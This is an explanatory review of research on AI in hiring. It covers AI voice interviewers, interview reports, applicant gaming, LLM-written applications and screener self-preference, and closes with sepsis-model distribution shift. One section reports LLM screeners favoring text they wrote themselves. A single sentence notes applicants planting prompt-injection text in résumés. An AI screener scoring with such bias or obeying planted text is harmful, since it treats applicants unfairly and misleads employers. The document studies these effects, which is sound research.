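*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) compares AI interviewers with human ones, using about 70,000 applications to PSG Global Solutions. The firm recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies.

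Eligible applicants were randomly assigned to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Recruiters and the AI used the same interview guide, which covered up to 14 topics, such as work history and career goals, and allowed follow-up questions. In the AI interviews, one program turned the applicant's speech into text, an LLM wrote the reply, and another program spoke it. Applicants who completed the interview then took a test of English and analytical skills. Human recruiters reviewed the interviews and test results and made all decisions about job offers.

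Applicants assigned to the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. They were also more likely to start work and to stay, and the people hired were no less productive. An earlier version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2025), gives detailed figures. In the table, the offer, start and one-month rates are shares of all applications assigned to each interviewer, and the last two rows are calculated from the same counts.

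| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 40,103 | 13,557 |
| Received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still employed after one month | 5.42% | 4.62% |
| Share of offers that led to a start | 68.0% | 64.7% |
| Share of starters still employed after one month | 81.9% | 82.0% |

The comparison includes applicants who never finished the interview, so weak applicants dropping out could not have raised the AI's offer rate. AI interviews had a higher offer rate even though the applicant refused to continue with an AI in about 5% of them and the system failed in 7%. The additional offers don't seem to have gone to worse candidates, since a slightly larger share of offers after AI interviews led to the candidate starting the job.

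In Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?* (2025), Jabarian notes that among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to be in the job a month later. He takes this as a sign that the AI does something better during the interview. But among people who started work, the share who stayed a month was the same in both groups. The AI interviews therefore led to more hires and fewer people who accepted an offer but never started.

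The higher offer rate has at least two possible explanations, and Jabarian and Henkel favor the one that AI interviews gathered better information. Half of the AI interviews covered ten or more topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones, partly because recruiters cut interviews short more often than the AI did when an applicant failed a requirement. The AI interviews also contained more back-and-forth, which is associated with offers in human-led interviews. In the 2026 version, Jabarian and Henkel add that the AI's interviews were more consistent with one another while still adapting to the applicant. That should make interviews more reliable, because an applicant's result depends less on which recruiter called.

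However, the study counts information as relevant to hiring if it predicts the recruiters' own decisions. The AI therefore supplied more of the information that recruiters respond to, but this doesn't show that they respond to the right information.

The other explanation is that the AI changed how recruiters graded. Recruiters graded the human interviews they had conducted themselves, but they graded the AI interviews without having taken part, knowing that an AI had conducted them. They gave applicants interviewed by the AI higher interview scores, mainly by awarding medium scores instead of low ones, and then relied less on the interview and more on the language test. The higher offer rate could partly reflect this change. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need a second recruiter to grade the human interviews as well. However, leniency alone fits poorly with the start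 rates, because lower standards should have let in more people who never turned up.

The recruiters had not expected these results. In a survey, 48% predicted lower retention after AI interviews and 13% predicted higher. PSG supplied the data but had no part in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm.

### What a report adds to a résumé

PSG used AI for an interview that applicants would have had anyway. Aka and colleagues tested a bigger change, adding an AI interview before the recruiter's first selection, when employers normally have only résumés.

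In one experiment, researchers varied only what recruiters could see. They advertised four technical jobs, invited all 4,323 applicants to an AI interview, and randomly split the 1,108 who completed it into two groups. Recruiters for one group saw each person's résumé and a keyword-based résumé score, while recruiters for the other group also saw the interview report. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone the recruiters shortlisted, without knowing which group each person had been in.

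Of the candidates shortlisted with the report, 46% passed this final interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. The gap was 17.5 percentage points with a standard error of 8.5, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 34 points. Everyone in the experiment had finished the AI interview, so the gap cannot come from a difference in willingness to take one. Recruiters with the report picked people who scored 5.55 points lower on their résumés on average but were 25 percentage points more likely to be rated at least mid-level in every skill. Each recruiter worked with only one group, so some of the gap could come from differences between the recruiters.

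The other experiment took place in a live hiring process for the front-end job, which drew 34,493 applicants. The platform sent 25,536 of them to an AI interview and the other 8,957 straight to ordinary résumé review. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group, and the hiring manager again did not know which group each person came from. Nineteen people from the AI group passed, compared with 12 from the résumé group, a difference of seven people, or 20 percentage points (standard error 11.8). When Aka and colleagues shuffled the group labels at random, a gap this large appeared about 15% of the time. After they adjusted for résumé score, age and gender, the gap grew to 26.2 points (standard error 11.7), and a gap that large appeared in about 3% of shuffles.

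The AI group was also nearly three times as large, and the best 35 people in a bigger pool tend to be better. In a simulation, this accounted for up to 4.5 of the 20 points. Together, the experiments make some benefit likely, but its size is very uncertain.

To check the LLM's ratings, Aka and colleagues hired a senior software developer with no ties to micro1 to read 60 interview transcripts and judge whether each applicant had shown any skill in React, JavaScript and CSS. The developer agreed with the LLM on 96.1% of 180 judgments and was stricter in all seven disagreements. This is good evidence that the LLM can tell some skill from none, but much weaker evidence that it can tell "Junior" from "Mid-level", the distinction the platform uses to decide who passes. Because the developer read the same transcripts, the check also could not detect interviews that failed to bring out what an applicant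 knew.

The ratings do identify people who list skills they may not have. About 21% of the people who completed the interview for the front-end job had a résumé listing at least one required skill in which the LLM rated them "Not Familiar", and 7.5% listed all three required skills but showed none of them in the interview. Some may have frozen or misunderstood the questions, but the developer's stricter judgments suggest that the LLM's ratings were not too harsh. A résumé screener that passed every test of ordering accuracy would still have credited these people with the skills they listed.

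The interview seems to help most when the résumé is thin. Aka and colleagues trained models on the records of 4,372 earlier candidates for 183 roles to predict who would pass the final human interview. They measured the models' performance by AUC, the ranking measure from the HireVue example. For junior candidates, adding the AI ratings to résumé scores and other conventional data raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.79. This means that when one candidate had passed and another had failed, the model ranked the wrong one higher about 21 times in 100 instead of 38. For everyone else, the AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.86. These candidates had already got past a recruiter who could see the AI ratings, so the figures may not hold for all applicants. Some recruiters may also have told the hiring manager what was in the report, which would inflate the gain.

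### Who finishes the interview

An interview provides no evidence about people who don't take it. In the live hiring process, 75% of the applicants invited to the AI interview never completed it. Recruiters could have shortlisted these applicants from their résumés, but in practice did not consider them.

Some of these people would have dropped out whatever the next step was. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) measured how many by randomly assigning 3,296 applicants for technology jobs in the United States to different next steps. When applicants only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% did so. When the next step was a live video interview with a person, 68% took part. Only 40% completed a recorded interview, in which applicants answer set questions without an interviewer.

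The recorded interviews deterred strong applicants about as much as everyone else. Among applicants in the top quarter by résumé score, 89% confirmed their interest by clicking the link, but only 40% completed a recorded interview. Avery and colleagues found a drop of 48 percentage points in this group and 45 overall, although Aka and colleagues cite their study as showing that the deterrence was concentrated among the most qualified. The format deterred women more than men. Men and women clicked the link at similar rates, but women completed the recorded interview 5.1 percentage points less often.

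In a separate survey experiment with 606 people who said they would apply for such jobs, those who imagined a recorded interview guessed that the employer had invited 35% of applicants, while those who imagined a live one guessed 21%. The recorded-interview group therefore saw the invitation as a weaker sign of success. They also rated the process as less fair.

These results do not apply directly to LLM agents, because a recorded interview cannot respond to the applicant. The use of AI itself seems to have had little effect on completion. Applicants who knew that software would score their answers were only 3 percentage points less likely to complete the interview than those who expected human scorers, a difference that could be due to chance. An AI that holds a conversation may deter fewer people. In the Philippines, 78% of applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer, although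 the AI called those who were slow to decide, explained the process and then asked them to choose.

Even letting applicants choose freely between an AI and a human interviewer has side effects. Jabarian and Henkel found that applicants who picked the AI had lower test scores than those who picked a person. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes follow-up research with PSG, which concluded that offering the choice helps firms and highly skilled applicants but hurts less experienced ones. The choice may therefore hurt the applicants who have the most to gain from an interview because their résumés are thin.

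Education, experience, gender and résumé score together explained less than 1% of the variation in who finished micro1's interview. Aka and colleagues looked up several thousand applicants on LinkedIn five months later. Of those who had completed the interview and failed it, 21% listed a new job, compared with 16% of those who had never completed it. The researchers suggest that people who finish are searching harder for work.

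If so, completing the interview is a sign of eagerness. An employer may value eagerness, but the interview is supposed to measure skill. A pipeline that considers only people who finish selects for eagerness as well as skill, and could easily miss a capable engineer who is fairly happy in another job.

The AI interview also took far more of applicants' time than it saved recruiters. Applicants who completed it spent about 4,170 hours on it in total. Aka and colleagues estimate that it cut recruiters' work from about 160 hours to 82, so applicants spent roughly 53 hours for each hour recruiters saved.

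### From a good interview to good work

Neither field experiment used job performance as its main outcome. For micro1's candidates, the outcome was passing a second interview. The judgment of a hiring manager who knows the work is a better measure than a keyword score, but interviews share weaknesses. Someone who talks fluently about code may impress both the LLM and the manager and still work slowly or badly, so agreement between the two interviews doesn't show that either predicts job performance.

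Staying for a month is a real outcome, but it depends on much besides ability. In the Philippine experiment, about 59% of the people who left did so by choice, often for another job, their studies or their families. The rest left mainly because of absences or failed performance checks. A mediocre worker can therefore last a month while a good one leaves early for a better offer. PSG still has reason to care about retention, because call centers lose staff quickly and must keep training replacements. But retention is a doubtful target variable for an employer that wants to know who will do the job well, as in the airline example.

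Jabarian and Henkel's finding that workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive suggests that a firm can let an AI do the questioning without ending up with worse staff, provided that people still make the decisions. It does not show that an AI can tell which applicants will be most productive, because people judged the applicants in that experiment.

Avery and colleagues followed applicants for longer. They compared the interview platform's software scores with professional recruiters' scores for the same interviews, and looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later. The software's scores were generally at least twice as good at predicting who had found a new job or role, who had moved out of unemployment, and who held a senior position. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and their view of the first answer influenced their view of the rest. This is evidence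 for automated scoring, although finding a job still means impressing another employer and does not show how well someone works. The software was also an older kind, combining RoBERTa, a language model from before the chatbot era, with a scoring model trained on more than 125,000 expert-rated interviews.

Research on human interviews gives some reason to expect AI interviews to work. In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same job-related questions and interviewers rate the answers on a common scale. Aka and colleagues cite a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter, which put the correlation between structured interviews and job performance at 0.51, the same as for tests of general mental ability. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) revised these figures in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. Validity studies usually cover only people an employer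 has hired, whose scores vary less than those of all applicants, and this makes correlations look smaller than they are. Earlier reviews had overcorrected for this. The revised estimate is 0.42 for structured interviews, still the highest of the selection methods reviewed, and 0.31 for mental ability tests. The estimate for unstructured interviews fell to 0.19.

A correlation of 0.42 corresponds to an R² of about 0.18, so even the best common method leaves most of the variation in performance unexplained. The gap between 0.42 and 0.19 is encouraging for AI interviewing, because software is good at keeping to a plan and applying one scale to everyone. But the 0.42 comes from interviews in which people asked the questions and judged the answers, and applicants usually could not have been reading replies from a chatbot. Aka and colleagues have no performance data to show whether micro1's ratings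 predict performance as well. The 0.42 is also an average over studies whose results varied widely, so an employer could not count on it even with human interviewers.

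## How applicants change what they submit

People gamed scoring tools long before chatbots, raising their scores without improving the quality those scores were meant to measure. Applicants can now use LLMs to rewrite an application in seconds, and some employers have replaced human readers with LLMs that give higher scores to certain kinds of writing. These two changes should be considered separately because easier rewriting causes problems even when a person reads every application.

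### The price of a higher score

Studies have found that children from homes with more books do better at school. A school could therefore use the number of books at home to choose its students, but this would stop working once parents learned of it and bought books that nobody read. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a general model of gaming.

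The model is a game with two players. The institution moves first and publishes a rule f that accepts or rejects each application. An applicant whose true features are x then submits the version y that maximizes

f(y) − c(x, y)

Here f(y) is the value of the decision to the applicant, and c(x, y) is the cost of making x look like y. The institution wants its decisions to be correct for the original x, so the model assumes that changing an application never makes anyone better qualified. That assumption holds for someone who buys books without reading them, but not for someone who studies for a test.

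Suppose applicants' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and an employer that wants people with true scores of at least 70 sets the pass mark there. Each applicant will spend up to 10 units of effort to pass, and each point added to a score takes 1 unit. Everyone with a true score above 60 then passes, and their average true score is 80, compared with 85 if nobody inflated their score. If a chatbot reduces the effort to 0.25 units per point, applicants can add up to 40 points, so everyone with a true score above 30 passes and the average drops to 65.

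Raising the pass mark does not always solve this problem. To admit only people with true scores above 70, the employer needs a pass mark of 80 when each extra point costs applicants 1. When each point costs 0.25, the mark would have to be 110, which is impossible because the scale ends at 100.

| Cost per added point | Pass mark | True score needed to pass | Average true score of those who pass |
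|---|---|---|---|
| No gaming | 70 | 70 | 85 |
| 1 | 70 | 60 | 80 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 30 | 65 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

A pass mark of 100 brings the average back to 80, but everyone who passes now submits the same score, so the employer can't rank them. If the cost falls to 0.1, everyone can reach 100 and the employer learns nothing from the test.

Raising the pass mark also works only if gaining a point takes everyone the same effort. Suppose half the applicants use a chatbot and spend 0.25 units of effort per point, while the other half work alone and spend 1. At a pass mark of 100, chatbot users need a true score above 60 and everyone else needs one above 90. No pass mark would admit someone with a true score of 85 who works alone and reject someone with a true score of 65 who uses the chatbot.

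Even when a higher mark works, it burdens qualified applicants. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) argues that guarding against gaming burdens the people being scored and can burden some groups more than others. In the example, applicants with true scores above 70 spend 1.67 on average when points cost 1 and the mark is 80. If points cost 0.25, the scale had no ceiling and the employer set the mark at 110, they would spend 6.25 on average. They would spend more even though each point costs less, because even someone with a perfect true score would have to add ten points.

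Hardt and colleagues proved that an institution can come close to the best possible rule when costs have a simple structure, as in the books example, where the cost is the price of the extra books. For costs in general, they showed that even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable. When *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) repeated their experimental setup, simulated gaming cut the accuracy of an ordinary classifier that did not account for gaming from 81% to about 54%, where guessing would have scored 50%. This is close to a worst case, because the simulated people knew the rule and responded to it perfectly, which real people rarely do.

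Institutions often try to prevent gaming by keeping their rules secret. Hardt and colleagues consider this a weak defense because information leaks and outsiders can learn a lot from past decisions. Secrecy is probably even weaker for an LLM screener. The criteria are often in the job advertisement, and an applicant can ask a public chatbot, perhaps the same model the employer uses, to grade successive drafts against them. With a vendor's private model, an outsider mostly had to apply and see what happened.

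### When effort is informative

According to the economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signaling, effort can make an application informative, whereas in the gaming model it only makes the score less accurate.

Suppose two applicants would each spend up to 10 hours to get an interview. The more capable one understands the job quickly and can write a tailored cover letter in 5 hours, while the weaker one would need 15, so only the capable one writes it. The employer can then use the letter to tell them apart, even if nothing in it is useful. If a chatbot cuts the time to one hour for both, both will send a tailored letter and the employer can no longer use it to tell them apart.

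Here it helps the employer that some applicants find the letter easier to write than others, although unequal difficulty did harm in the gaming example. The letter is a good signal only as long as the people who find it easier are the capable ones, rather than those with better chatbots.

### What happened on Freelancer.com

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested whether job applications worked as this kind of signal, and whether they stopped working as one because of LLMs. They used data from Freelancer.com, where clients hire people for one-off digital tasks. A freelancer applies with a short written proposal and a price. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications those jobs received. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In April 2023 the site gave some paying members a button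 that writes a proposal from the job post and the freelancer's profile.

Galdin and Silbert measured how well a proposal was tailored to the job by having an LLM answer nine questions about it, each scored 0, 1 or 2. Five questions were about the specific job, such as whether the freelancer had read the details and understood how complex the task was. The other four covered general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. The job-specific answers counted double, but not at all if the proposal was nearly a copy of another by the same freelancer. The total ranged from 0 to 18.

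Before ChatGPT, raising this score by one standard deviation improved a freelancer's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $25.67, a large cut given that the average winning price was $113. After March 2024, the same increase had the effect of a $14.85 cut.

The earlier premium on tailoring made sense because freelancers who spent longer on an application got higher tailoring scores and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating if hired. Freelancers spent an average of about a minute and a half reading the post and writing the proposal, so a chatbot had to replace very little work to make tailoring an unreliable sign of effort. Among later proposals written with the site's tool, those that took longer tended to score lower on tailoring, and tailoring no longer predicted a five-star rating. Time spent still predicted one, but clients couldn't see it, and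 if the site began to show it, freelancers could leave the page open for longer.

Galdin and Silbert then estimated how losing the signal would affect hiring. They modeled the pre-ChatGPT market, then simulated it with proposals that carry no information, so that clients see only prices and facts such as reputation and country. In the simulation, clients hired freelancers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

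These figures come from a counterfactual simulation, and nobody observed such a shift after ChatGPT came out. The simulation removes the signal completely, but real clients still paid something for tailoring in 2024. Ability is also a model estimate, based on freelancers' prices and effort.

The simulated effect is large for two reasons. Reputation and other visible facts account for only about 3% of the variation in ability, so they are a poor substitute for the proposal. More capable freelancers also tend to have higher costs, so they struggle to compete on price. Clients end up about as well off as before because they pay less for weaker hires, and freelancers bear most of the loss.

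In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) study what clients did when the writing tool arrived. They examined 5.8 million applications to about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023. Their simpler measure of tailoring is how closely the important words in a proposal match those in the job post, on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared freelancers whose membership plan included the tool with those whose plan didn't, and estimated that using it raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. People who had previously sent generic proposals gained the most.

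Before the launch, a proposal that scored 0.1 higher was 0.37 percentage points more likely to get a callback, meaning that the client opened a private chat. Afterward, the advantage was 0.18 points, 52% smaller. The link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Clients started discounting tailored proposals within a month, and clients who had hired on the site before discounted them more than newcomers did.

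The value of tailoring fell by 70% for proposals written with the tool and by 36% for those written without it. Some of the second group were probably written with ChatGPT. But clients couldn't see who had used the tool, so freelancers who wrote careful proposals themselves probably got less credit too.

Clients relied more on work histories instead. The link between callbacks and a freelancer's reputation score, which summarizes past jobs and reviews, grew by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs were filled or completed, or in what they paid. This is compatible with the simulation by Galdin and Silbert, in which the number of hires also barely changed and the harm came from changes in who was hired. Cui and colleagues did not measure the ability of the people hired, so their results can't show whether work histories made up for the lost signal. Most employers also have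 less other information about applicants than clients on Freelancer.com, who can read reviews of an applicant's previous jobs.

### Cover letters in other settings

*Labor market signals* (2026), accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics*, reports two field experiments that also found that LLMs make cover letters less informative. The LLMs improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but this did not lead to more interviews. Most of the improvement was in standardized passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using LLMs, they placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves.

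None of this directly shows that employers pick worse people. Cui and colleagues cite one experiment that comes closer, in which Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) found that generative AI can make screening less accurate.

Some writing help probably makes screening more accurate. Cui and colleagues also cite a study by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton of an older tool that mainly corrected spelling and grammar. Job seekers who had it were hired more often, and their employers were no less satisfied. If a job requires little writing, spelling mistakes are a distraction, and an employer loses nothing when software removes them. Software makes screening less accurate when it supplies the evidence an employer was relying on, such as signs that the applicant has understood the task.

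People made the hiring decisions on Freelancer.com, and recruiters read the letters in the field experiments. An employer that replaced its LLM screener with a human recruiter would therefore still have this problem.

### When an LLM reads what an LLM wrote

An LLM screener creates a new problem if it scores text from some chatbots higher than equally good text from other chatbots or from people. Researchers use the term "self-preference" for a model's tendency to favor text it generated.

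The largest estimates of self-preference come from *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025). They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots were common and had LLMs write a new opening summary for each, based on the rest of the résumé. Each model then chose between its own summary and the original. After adjusting for length, tone and other features of the text, Xu and colleagues found a self-preference of 67% to 82% in the five larger models. These figures are how often a model picked its own summary minus how often it picked the original, so GPT-4o's 82% means it picked its own about 91% of the time.

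The models might have written better summaries, so Xu and colleagues asked 18 people to rate a sample. The three models in this check still tended to choose their own summary when the raters thought the human-written one was better.

Preferences between models were weaker and less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 favored its own text over that of two other models by 12% and 15.5%, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's text to its own. None of the differences between models was statistically significant when human ratings were the standard of quality.

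Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool had two résumés for each of five people, one with the original summary and one with a summary the screener wrote. The screener picked four of the ten. Résumés with the screener's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation, and the gaps were largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

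These results probably overstate the problem for an employer today. The models are now old, and in the main test they were given only two short summaries and no job description, so there was little to judge except style.

In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test with newer models. Eleven LLMs used real CVs to write cover letters for ten jobs with 50 candidates each, and nine of the LLMs screened the applications, grading each from 1 to 10. When the screeners saw only the letter, candidates scored 0.45 points above average if Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most favored writer, had written it, and 0.53 points below average if Llama 3.1 8B, the least favored, had. When the screeners also saw the CV, the largest advantage shrank to 0.12 points. Self-preference in that setting ranged from about zero for Claude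 Haiku 4.5 to 0.22 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Even small differences can change a shortlist. Pagan and colleagues split each job's candidates into the 25 that a screener had scored highest on their CVs alone and the 25 it had scored lowest. They then gave each group letters from a different model. In the worst pairing, about 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates lost their place because of the difference in letters. About two of the 25 lost their place even when everyone used the same model, because adding any letter reorders some candidates with close scores.

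In that worst pairing, the stronger candidates used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs on a laptop. Pagan and colleagues use such models to represent applicants who can't pay for a subscription, and conclude that screeners disadvantage poorer applicants. That conclusion seems too strong, since several companies offer free versions of their commercial chatbots. Applicants who use no chatbot may be most at risk. This test didn't include them, but they did badly in the comparisons by Xu and colleagues.

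The two studies suggest different causes. Xu and colleagues suspect that models recognize their own text. Pagan and colleagues measured 20 features of the letters, such as length, readability and emotional tone, and found that these explained almost all of the differences between writers, leaving little for recognition to explain. When the screeners saw only the letter, all nine rewarded a close match to the job advertisement more than any other feature.

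Clients on Freelancer.com learned within a month to give less weight to a similar match with the job advertisement. An LLM screener has no such experience to learn from, and will probably keep rewarding a close match until someone changes the model or its instructions. The comparison is rough, because the two studies measured the match differently and Pagan and colleagues did not test a screener that had been warned about chatbots. But it suggests that an LLM may be easier to game than an experienced recruiter. It may be no easier to game than older software that ranks résumés by keywords, since copying words from the advertisement works on that software too.

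Some applicants also plant text in their résumés to sway the screener. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* that the advantage fades as more applicants do it.

### Reducing the preference

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they told the screener to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. In the other, they combined the screener's vote with those of two very small models that showed little self-preference.

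| Screener | Self-preference before | After the instruction | After the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The vote looks more effective, but most of the improvement could come from adding noise. If the two extra voters flipped coins, half the time they would agree and so decide the outcome at random, which alone would halve the screener's self-preference. Random votes would also make the panel worse at telling good applicants from bad ones. Xu and colleagues measured how far the preference fell, but not whether the panel still picked the better applicant. An employer would need to test both, especially since small models do poorly at ranking résumés and are sensitive to harmless rewording.

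Pagan and colleagues recommend testing whether a screener treats different writers evenly before choosing it, and testing again as models change. The test has to match how the employer will use the model. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the least even-handed of the nine models when it saw only letters and the most even-handed when it also saw the CV.

An employer could also stop scoring cover letters. That would remove the effect of who wrote the letter, and if letters are no longer a good sign of ability, the employer would lose little useful information. Applicants can have a chatbot rewrite their CVs too, but an employer can check a job title or a degree.

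### Evidence that is harder to fake

Detecting AI-written text is not a promising defense. Cui and colleagues describe current detectors as unreliable, and a detector would also flag people who only used AI to fix their grammar. The alternatives are all attempts to make the evidence once again hard to fake.

Verified work histories do this well, because a freelancer can't produce fifty good reviews with a chatbot, but newcomers have no history to verify. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an employer who sees each applicant's qualifications and work history but has to infer other qualities from what the applicant reports. The more that applicants with similar records differ in their ability to manipulate those reports, the closer the best hiring rule comes to ignoring the reports and relying only on the records. The pass-mark example had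 the same difficulty, since no mark worked for both chatbot users and everyone else.

Qian and Yu propose a two-track compromise. The employer accepts people with strong records directly and lets some people it would otherwise exclude compete through their reports. This gives newcomers a way in while limiting how many decisions depend on easily manipulated material.

Live tasks give newcomers a better chance to show what they can do. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live conversations and perhaps live tests for more valuable jobs. She also suggests short trial contracts, in which someone does the first 10% of a job before the client commits to the rest. A paid trial gives the most direct evidence, since the employer sees the work itself. Trials suit freelance projects better than permanent jobs, because few people can leave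 one job to try out for another.

The benefit of a live test depends on how many unqualified people it catches. In the hiring model of *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026), the employer makes a mistake when an applicant who doesn't understand the subject passes the test. The number of mistakes is proportional to 1 − τ, where τ is the test's accuracy. Raising τ from 0.8 to 0.9 therefore halves the mistakes, and anything that helps people cheat increases them.

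### Help during a live interview

During a live remote interview, an applicant may be using a second program that listens to the questions and shows answers on the screen. The follow-up questions that make AI interviews more informative than résumés offer limited protection, because a chatbot can answer those too.

A search found no study that measured how often applicants get such help, how much it raises their ratings, or how reliably proctoring software catches it. The micro1 experiments are some indirect evidence that most good ratings don't come from hidden chatbots, since people shortlisted with the help of AI interview reports did better in the hiring manager's interview. But applicants may have used the same help in that interview too.

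Proctoring software, such as the program that produces the proctoring score in micro1's reports, checks for signs of cheating. Even a fairly accurate program would flag many honest people. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants get hidden help, and the software flags 80% of them and 5% of the others. It would flag 80 people who cheated and 45 who didn't, so more than a third of the people flagged would be honest, and it would miss 20 cheaters. These rates are invented, but any employer that rejects people because of a flag needs to know the real ones. Using a flag as a reason for a second conversation would be safer.

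Some employers may not mind if applicants use a chatbot. If programmers will routinely use one at work, a test that bans it measures something slightly different from the job. The employer could give everyone the same tool and set a task that is still hard with it, such as finding the mistakes in a program that the chatbot wrote. This also makes the cost of help more equal, although people who have used the tool before will still have an advantage.

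When a job requires people to know things themselves, a final in-person interview makes it much harder for applicants to get hidden help, and it is feasible for a few finalists. It protects the employer better than it protects applicants. Someone who cheated in the remote round may fail in person, but the honest applicant who narrowly lost a place to them has already been rejected.

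## New patients, new settings and new model versions

A score can also fail when nobody is trying to raise it. A hospital may buy a model built with data from other hospitals, or keep one for years while its patients, treatments and record-keeping change. Either can cause distribution shift, a mismatch between the cases a model was built on and the cases it now scores. The best evidence on this comes from health care, where records are detailed and staff soon learn whether a patient became seriously ill.

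### What can change

Much of this evidence concerns sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages organs and is often fatal. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use a model to estimate each patient's risk. The model learns from past patients to estimate P(y | x), the probability that a patient will develop sepsis (y) given what their record contains (x).

The mix of patients can change, which makes some kinds of record more common and others rarer. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts from a widely used model as COVID-19 reached the United States. Three weeks before their first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day. Hospitals had canceled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average.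 Nurses had 43% more alerts to deal with, but the researchers did not check how many were right.

A model's alerts are less often right when the illness is rarer, even if the model is just as good at telling sick patients from others. Suppose a model flags 60% of the patients who will develop sepsis and 10% of those who won't. If 70 of 1,000 patients will develop it, the model flags 42 of them and 93 others, so 31% of its alerts are right. In a hospital where only 20 of 1,000 will develop it, the model flags 12 of them and 98 others, so 11% of its alerts are right.

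The relationship between the record and the outcome, P(y | x), can change too. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of statins, which lower the risk of heart disease. Once many patients take them, a model fitted to older records overstates the risk for people whose records otherwise look the same. COVID-19 also changed this relationship. A fever had often been a sign of bacterial sepsis, but in spring 2020 it was often a sign of the new virus, and the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts that April.

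Finally, the patients and their illnesses may stay the same while staff record them differently. In October 2015, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston switched its diagnosis codes from the ICD-9 standard to ICD-10. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues used the hospital's intensive-care records to study how this switch affects a model. They built imitations of a commercial sepsis model from the kinds of data it was known to use, trained them on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on later patients.

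By 2017–2019, the neural network's AUC had fallen from 0.729 to 0.525, close to guessing. Without the diagnosis codes, it fell only from 0.716 to 0.671. But a simpler model, a logistic regression, lost about 0.08 with or without the codes, so the codes were not the only cause. The hospital had also begun taking fewer laboratory samples early in a patient's stay. The standard definition of sepsis depends on when staff order such samples, so the recorded start of sepsis moved from about 9 hours after arrival to 12.

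An ordinary accuracy test would have missed all of this. Developers often set aside a random sample of patients for testing, which puts patients from every year in both the training and the test data. When Yang and colleagues split the data this way, the neural network had an AUC of 0.787.

The damage is sometimes smaller. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, a sepsis model trained on records from 2008 to 2010 was still usable in 2017–2019. For every 100 intensive-care patients, it missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and raised false alarms for seven more of the 89 without it.

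### The Epic sepsis model

The alerts in those 24 hospitals came from a model made by Epic Systems, which sells the medical-records software that more than half of US hospitals use. Epic released the model in 2018. It was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient and converts the total into a risk, and it used the same weights at every hospital. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

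Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. It raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%. About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Alerts are most useful for patients whom doctors have overlooked, but the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

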